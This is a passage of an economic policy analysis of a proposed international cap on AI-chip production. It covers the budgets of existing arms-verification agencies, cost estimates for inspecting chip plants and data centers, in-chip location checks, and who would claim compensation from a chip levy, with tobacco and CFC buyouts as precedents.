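Three international agencies verify limits on weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power plants to bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is building a system to detect nuclear tests, although the test-ban treaty is not yet in force.

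The budgets below come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), OPCW (2025) and CTBTO's *The Organization*. The IAEA's staff count comes from Di Sario's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (2026). Dollar figures assume $1.15 to the euro.

| Agency | Regular budget, 2026 | Part for verification | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442 million ($508 million) | €171 million ($197 million) | about 2,500 |
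| OPCW | €83 million ($95 million) | €33 million ($38 million) | about 500 |
| CTBTO | $139 million | not separate | over 300 |

The three regular budgets total about $740 million, or 0.3 percent of $260 billion. The IAEA's figure is somewhat low because its program for 2026 includes another €188 million of work that depends on voluntary contributions.

The IAEA says its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 sites in 2024, which works out to about $150,000 a year in verification spending per site. In 2023 they spent just over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per site. The OPCW plans 210 inspections of chemical companies in 2026. Its verification budget comes to about $180,000 per inspection, but that budget also covers work on weapons stocks.

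IAEA members often pay their dues late. In June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Nearly a third of the 2025 dues, €124 million, was also unpaid (EU statement on the agency's accounts). A chip cap would depend on the United States and China. Together they are due to pay 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, and they have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

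An agency funded by a chip levy would not have to wait for dues, because chip firms would pay before their chips left the packaging plant. The agency should receive a fixed sum, because if its income rose and fell with levy revenue, its managers would have a financial reason to prefer whichever cap raised the most money.

### What a chip cap would need

Verifying the cap is the cheaper task. Inspectors would count AI chips at the plants that make and package them, compare the count with the memory makers' shipments, and confirm that no other plant was making any. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, in which between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

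Chips hidden before the cap took effect would not violate a limit on production, but they would matter if the same agreement restricted AI training, as most proposals do. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

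Restrictions on training also require inspectors to know what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring features in the chips themselves. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic from outside would give only clues. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could start physical inspections now, but inspections take a lot of labor and occasional visits leave gaps in monitoring. Continuous monitoring by people is expensive because covering all 168 hours of a week takes about five inspectors per post.

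Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total cost. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the costs but gives no figures for them. It predicts that the monitoring hardware would be cheap because developers could adapt existing technology.

The cost per person is easier to find. The Congressional Budget Office, which prices bills for the US Congress, estimated that up to 25 new export-control experts and their reports would cost about $10 million a year, or $400,000 per expert. The test-ban organization spends up to $460,000 per staff member, including equipment. The IAEA has about 800 inspectors, according to The Korea Times. Its verification budget, excluding administration, is about $250,000 per inspector. Pay is probably less than half of each figure, since an OPCW inspector earns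 about $105,000 a year.

The next table uses $400,000 per person. The numbers of sites and staff are assumptions, as are the costs of equipment.

| Part of the system | Low estimate assumes | High estimate assumes | Yearly cost, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at chip, memory and packaging plants | 30 plants, 10 people each | 60 plants, 30 people each | 120–720 |
| Chip registry and search for hidden sites | 200 people | 1,500 people | 80–600 |
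| Inspectors at data centers | 200 sites, 10 people each | 1,000 sites, 20 people each | 800–8,000 |
| Cameras and sensors at data centers | $1 million per site | $3 million per site | 200–3,000 |
| Additions to chips | software only | 5% on designers' component costs | 0–5,000 |
| Total | | | 1,200–17,300 |

The measures in the first two rows are enough to verify an output cap and would cost $0.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Monitoring what data centers compute accounts for most of the remaining cost. The low total would pay for 2,500 people, as many as the IAEA employs. The high total would pay for more than 23,000, and a new agency would struggle to recruit that many qualified people however much it paid.

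The total would be 0.5 to 7 percent of the revenue at the middle capture rate. If governments gave most quotas away and collected only $50 billion, the high estimate of the total would be a third of that revenue.

The number of data centers matters more than anything else in the table. The world will have about 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, so 1,000 sites would hold an average of 60,000 each. But the treaty draft in If Anyone Builds It requires owners to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site within 120 days. If just 1 percent of the world's chips were in clusters of 50, there would be 12,000 such clusters, and ten inspectors at each would cost $48 billion a year. Governments could buy the chips in those clusters for about $5 billion, even after the cap raised their price by half.

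### Hardware in the chips

Estimates for features built into chips are the least certain. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that companies could add location checks with a software update. The chip would answer a signal from a known place, and the delay in its reply would show its position to within about 50 miles. The group campaigns for the bill, but working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. A location check could help a registry find smuggled chips, but it would not show what they were computing.

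CBO (2026) estimated that answering the government's information requests under that bill would cost firms without export licenses little, because it expected them to have the information. It did not count the cost of security features required for an export license, because companies have no right to a license and US budget law therefore does not treat its conditions as a mandate. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require the government to analyze what chip security features would cost, which suggests that lawmakers do not have a good estimate either.

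The larger cost may fall on users. If security features made every chip 1 percent slower, buyers who spend $551 billion a year on AI chips would lose computing worth about $5.5 billion, as much as the high estimate for the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, which would prevent large training runs. These limits should do little harm to text services but might force operators to block image generation, which would be expensive.

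### Who would ask for compensation

The claims on the money depend on how much the levy takes. The figures here assume a 30 percent cut, an elasticity of 0.9 and a levy that collects half the rent from the designers.

Chip designers now earn about $406 billion a year above what they pay suppliers, counting what cloud companies save with their own chips. Under the cap they would receive $573 billion, pay suppliers about $101 billion and pay a levy of $260 billion. That would leave them $212 billion, which is $194 billion a year less than now. Nvidia would bear almost four-fifths of the loss.

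TSMC and the memory makers earn about $72 billion a year from AI chips, and a 30 percent cut in orders would cost them $22 billion. TSMC could sell its spare logic wafers to phone makers, but few other customers need its packaging lines.

Memory makers could lose more on ordinary memory than on HBM. In 2027 a 30 percent cut in HBM would free about 9 percent of their wafers, enough to raise the output of ordinary memory by 13 percent. If demand for ordinary memory had an elasticity of 0.5, its price would fall by about a fifth, and revenue from it would fall by roughly $100 billion a year. Buyers of phones and computers would gain what the memory makers lost. The memory makers have a weak claim to this revenue, since much of the present price is due to the AI boom.

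**Holders of contracts.** Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. A 30 percent cut in planned output would leave about $61 billion of the $203 billion without a use, and a freeze on the number of chips, which would cut output by 43 percent, would leave $87 billion.

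Suppliers would lose less than either figure, because they would not have to make the canceled parts. About half of what designers pay them is profit, so roughly $30 billion would compensate them for a 30 percent cut. They could also resell the memory. But Nvidia has told investors that it may prepay suppliers or help finance their new factories, and if it did, it would have its own losses to claim.

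Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, most of it for the data-center campus in Ohio, and has $32 billion of agreements to share revenue with cloud companies. A cap would make these commitments safer where the chips are already installed, because the rent on those chips would rise. But a campus still waiting for its chips might never earn enough to pay its lenders, who would then turn to Nvidia for the money.

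**Owners of unfinished data centers.** If buildings, power equipment and cooling cost 50 cents for every dollar of chips, a year's chips would need about $275 billion of this infrastructure. A 30 percent cut would leave $83 billion of it without chips. Some of that money would still be unspent, and if half were, the loss would be about $41 billion. Finished buildings with a power connection would keep some value, because owners would run old chips for longer and need somewhere to put them.

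**Chip buyers.** Buyers would pay $187 billion more each year for the chips they still received. They would also lose about $35 billion a year on chips they no longer bought, which is how much more those chips were worth to them than the old price. Their total loss would be about $223 billion a year. Cloud companies with many old chips would gain from the price rise, so AI developers and other firms that rent their computing have the strongest claims among buyers.

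If TSMC earned 30 percent less from AI chips, Taiwan would lose about $0.8 billion a year in corporate tax. South Korea would lose more because its companies would also lose sales of ordinary memory. SK Hynix and Samsung account for more than three-quarters of the three memory makers' sales, so they would lose about $95 billion of sales on HBM and ordinary memory together. At TSMC's tax rate of 16 percent, South Korea would lose about $15 billion a year in tax.

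The designers' home countries, mainly the United States, would lose about $31 billion of tax on the designers' $194 billion. These governments would probably recover it by taking a share of the levy.

| Claimant | Loss, billions of dollars | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | 194 | yearly |
| Suppliers, on AI chips | 22 | yearly |
| Chip buyers | 223 | yearly |
| South Korean treasury | 15 | yearly |
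| Taiwanese treasury | 1 | yearly |
| Suppliers with canceled Nvidia orders | about 30 | once |
| Owners of unfinished data centers | 41–83 | once |

The rows overlap because suppliers with canceled orders would lose some of the same profit that appears in the second row, and a treasury would recover most of the tax it lost if governments compensated the companies. Even without the overlapping rows, the designers, suppliers and buyers would lose $439 billion a year, more than the $260 billion the levy would raise.

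### Why a levy cannot repay everyone

A higher levy would not close the gap. Suppose the state takes the whole rent and then pays producers enough to restore their former profit. Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity before the cap, p₁ and q₁ the price and quantity under it, and c the production cost. The state is left with

(p₁ − c) × q₁ − (p₀ − c) × q₀

The first product is what the industry would earn under the cap without a levy, and the second is what it earned before the cap. The state therefore keeps only the change in industry profit that the cap alone would have caused. Research and overhead costs cancel out if they stay the same.

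The capture rate also doesn't change how much is left after producers recover their losses, provided the industry keeps whatever the state does not collect. At 50 percent, the levy raises about $260 billion and the producers need $216 billion. At 80 percent, it raises about $418 billion and they need $374 billion, so a little over $40 billion is left in both cases.

The same expression can be written as

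(p₁ − p₀) × q₁ − (p₀ − c) × (q₀ − q₁)

A cap makes buyers pay more for the chips they still get, and producers lose the profit they used to earn on chips they no longer make. If the state restored producers' profits and also returned the extra money to buyers, it would be short by that lost profit. This shortfall occurs whenever a cap reduces output and chips used to sell for more than their production cost, whatever the elasticity of demand.

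A B200 costs the supply chain about $2,700 to make, and someone was willing to pay at least $35,000 for it. When a cap stops the chip from being made, producers and buyers together lose at least $32,300. A levy can move money between them but cannot recover that loss.

The next table applies this to Nvidia under a 30 percent cut, in billions of dollars a year. Buyers' losses include the value of the chips they go without. The final column is the amount a government would have to raise from other sources to compensate Nvidia and its buyers in full.

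| Elasticity | Left after restoring Nvidia's profit | Buyers' loss | Shortfall after repaying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +217 | 369 | 152 |
| 0.9 | +50 | 174 | 124 |
| 1 | +32 | 154 | 122 |
| 1.33 | −4 | 110 | 114 |
| 2 | −38 | 70 | 108 |

The money left for the state varies widely with the elasticity, but the shortfall varies much less and cannot fall below $97 billion, which is 30 percent of Nvidia's current rent.

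Nvidia's figures alone overstate how much of the levy would be left after compensation, because part of what Nvidia saves by making fewer chips is revenue its suppliers lose. At an elasticity of 0.9, the state would keep $50 billion after restoring Nvidia's profit. If it compensated every designer and supplier in the chain, it would keep a little over $40 billion from a much larger market, which would still cover the high estimate for verification. Above an elasticity of about 1.13, restoring the whole chain's profit would cost more than the levy raised.

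These sums leave out the harm a cap is meant to prevent. At an elasticity of 0.9, a 30 percent cut would cost the supply chain and its customers about $180 billion a year, net of transfers between them. If the cap lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe each year by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth that cost to anyone who valued avoiding the catastrophe at more than $180 trillion, about one and a half times the world's yearly economic output. People who expect the catastrophe to be human extinction would value avoiding it far more highly. People who think the cap would not change the risk would count the $180 billion as a pure loss.

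The calculation also treats the price buyers will pay for a chip as its value. The true loss is smaller if some uses of AI harm other people, for instance through fraud, and larger if AI companies cannot charge for all the good their products do. The gain to owners of chips already in use does not change the result, because users of computing pay for it through higher rents.

### How governments have bought out industries

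Governments have usually paid a fixed sum to end a claim rather than try to restore an industry's profits permanently. The American tobacco buyout of 2004 was one of the largest such payments. Since the 1930s the federal government had kept tobacco prices up by limiting how much each farm could sell. It gave out the quotas for free, and many owners later rented them to other growers. When Congress ended the system, it paid owners $7 and growers $3 per pound of quota, in ten yearly installments. Cigarette makers and importers covered the cost, about $10 billion, through a charge based on their market share.

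Tobacco then sold for about $1.90 a pound, so the payments came to around five years of sales. At the same ratio, a buyout of 30 percent of AI-chip output would cost about $830 billion, more than three years of revenue at the middle capture rate. The comparison is loose because the tobacco buyout lifted a limit on production instead of imposing one, and farmers could go on growing tobacco. The clearest lesson is that owners came to treat free quotas as property, and the government had to pay to take them back.

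The closure of China's CFC plants is a closer comparison to a chip cap. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance under the Montreal Protocol, agreed to pay China $150 million to end production by 2010. China was making roughly 47,000 metric tons a year, so the payment came to about $3.20 per kilogram of yearly output, probably equal to one to two years of sales. At the same ratio, compensation for 30 percent of AI-chip output would be a single payment of $165 billion to $330 billion, or about eight to fifteen months of levy revenue.

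The fund paid in installments, after auditors checked that the plants were keeping to the schedule. Payments for chips could work the same way, which would give Taiwan and South Korea a reason to keep admitting inspectors. But in 2018, years after the last payment, scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### Partial compensation or none

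The best argument for paying some of the losers is that a cap needs their cooperation, especially Taiwan's and South Korea's. Compensating both governments for lost tax would cost about $16 billion a year, or 6 percent of the revenue at the middle capture rate. Taiwan would probably ask for far more than its $0.8 billion share, because it has more power over the cap than any other government and sees its chip industry as protection against China.

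Some companies also have a reasonable claim to compensation on grounds of fairness, because they started data centers or bought parts while chip production was unlimited and could not have planned for a cap. If governments ruin such firms without notice, lenders may charge more to finance later large projects, including ones that governments want. U.S. law would probably not require the government to pay, because courts rarely treat a rule that only lowers a company's profits as a taking of its property.

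These one-time claims would come due before most of the money came in. Compensation for canceled orders and unfinished buildings would cost about $71 billion in the first year. Verification and the two treasuries could add $33 billion. Under the pattern of long contracts in the earlier invented example, sellers would receive only 47 percent of the rent created by the cap in the first year, or about $88 billion. A government that taxed only this rent would have to borrow or spread the one-time payments over several years.

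Nvidia's claim to compensation is by far the largest and probably the weakest. If Nvidia paid the levy in proportion to its sales, its data-center business would still earn about $130 billion a year after operating expenses. A year ago the whole company was earning $144 billion a year, and investors were happy to hold its shares. Full compensation would therefore mostly protect profit that Nvidia has gained in the past year.

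Critics of any compensation can point to the American CFC tax. Congress did not pay chemical companies for the sales they lost, and the companies still developed substitutes. If AI chips create a serious risk for people who never agreed to it, those people have a better claim to the money than the shareholders who profited from the chips. Compensating shareholders would also leave governments less money for verification and AI safety research.

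A promise of compensation could also make the problem worse before the cap began, because companies that expected governments to pay for canceled orders would have less reason to limit what they ordered. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months without any such promise, which shows how quickly claims could grow. Governments that intended to compensate anyone would need to announce a cutoff date with the first proposal for a cap, and refuse to pay for anything companies ordered or started to build after that date.
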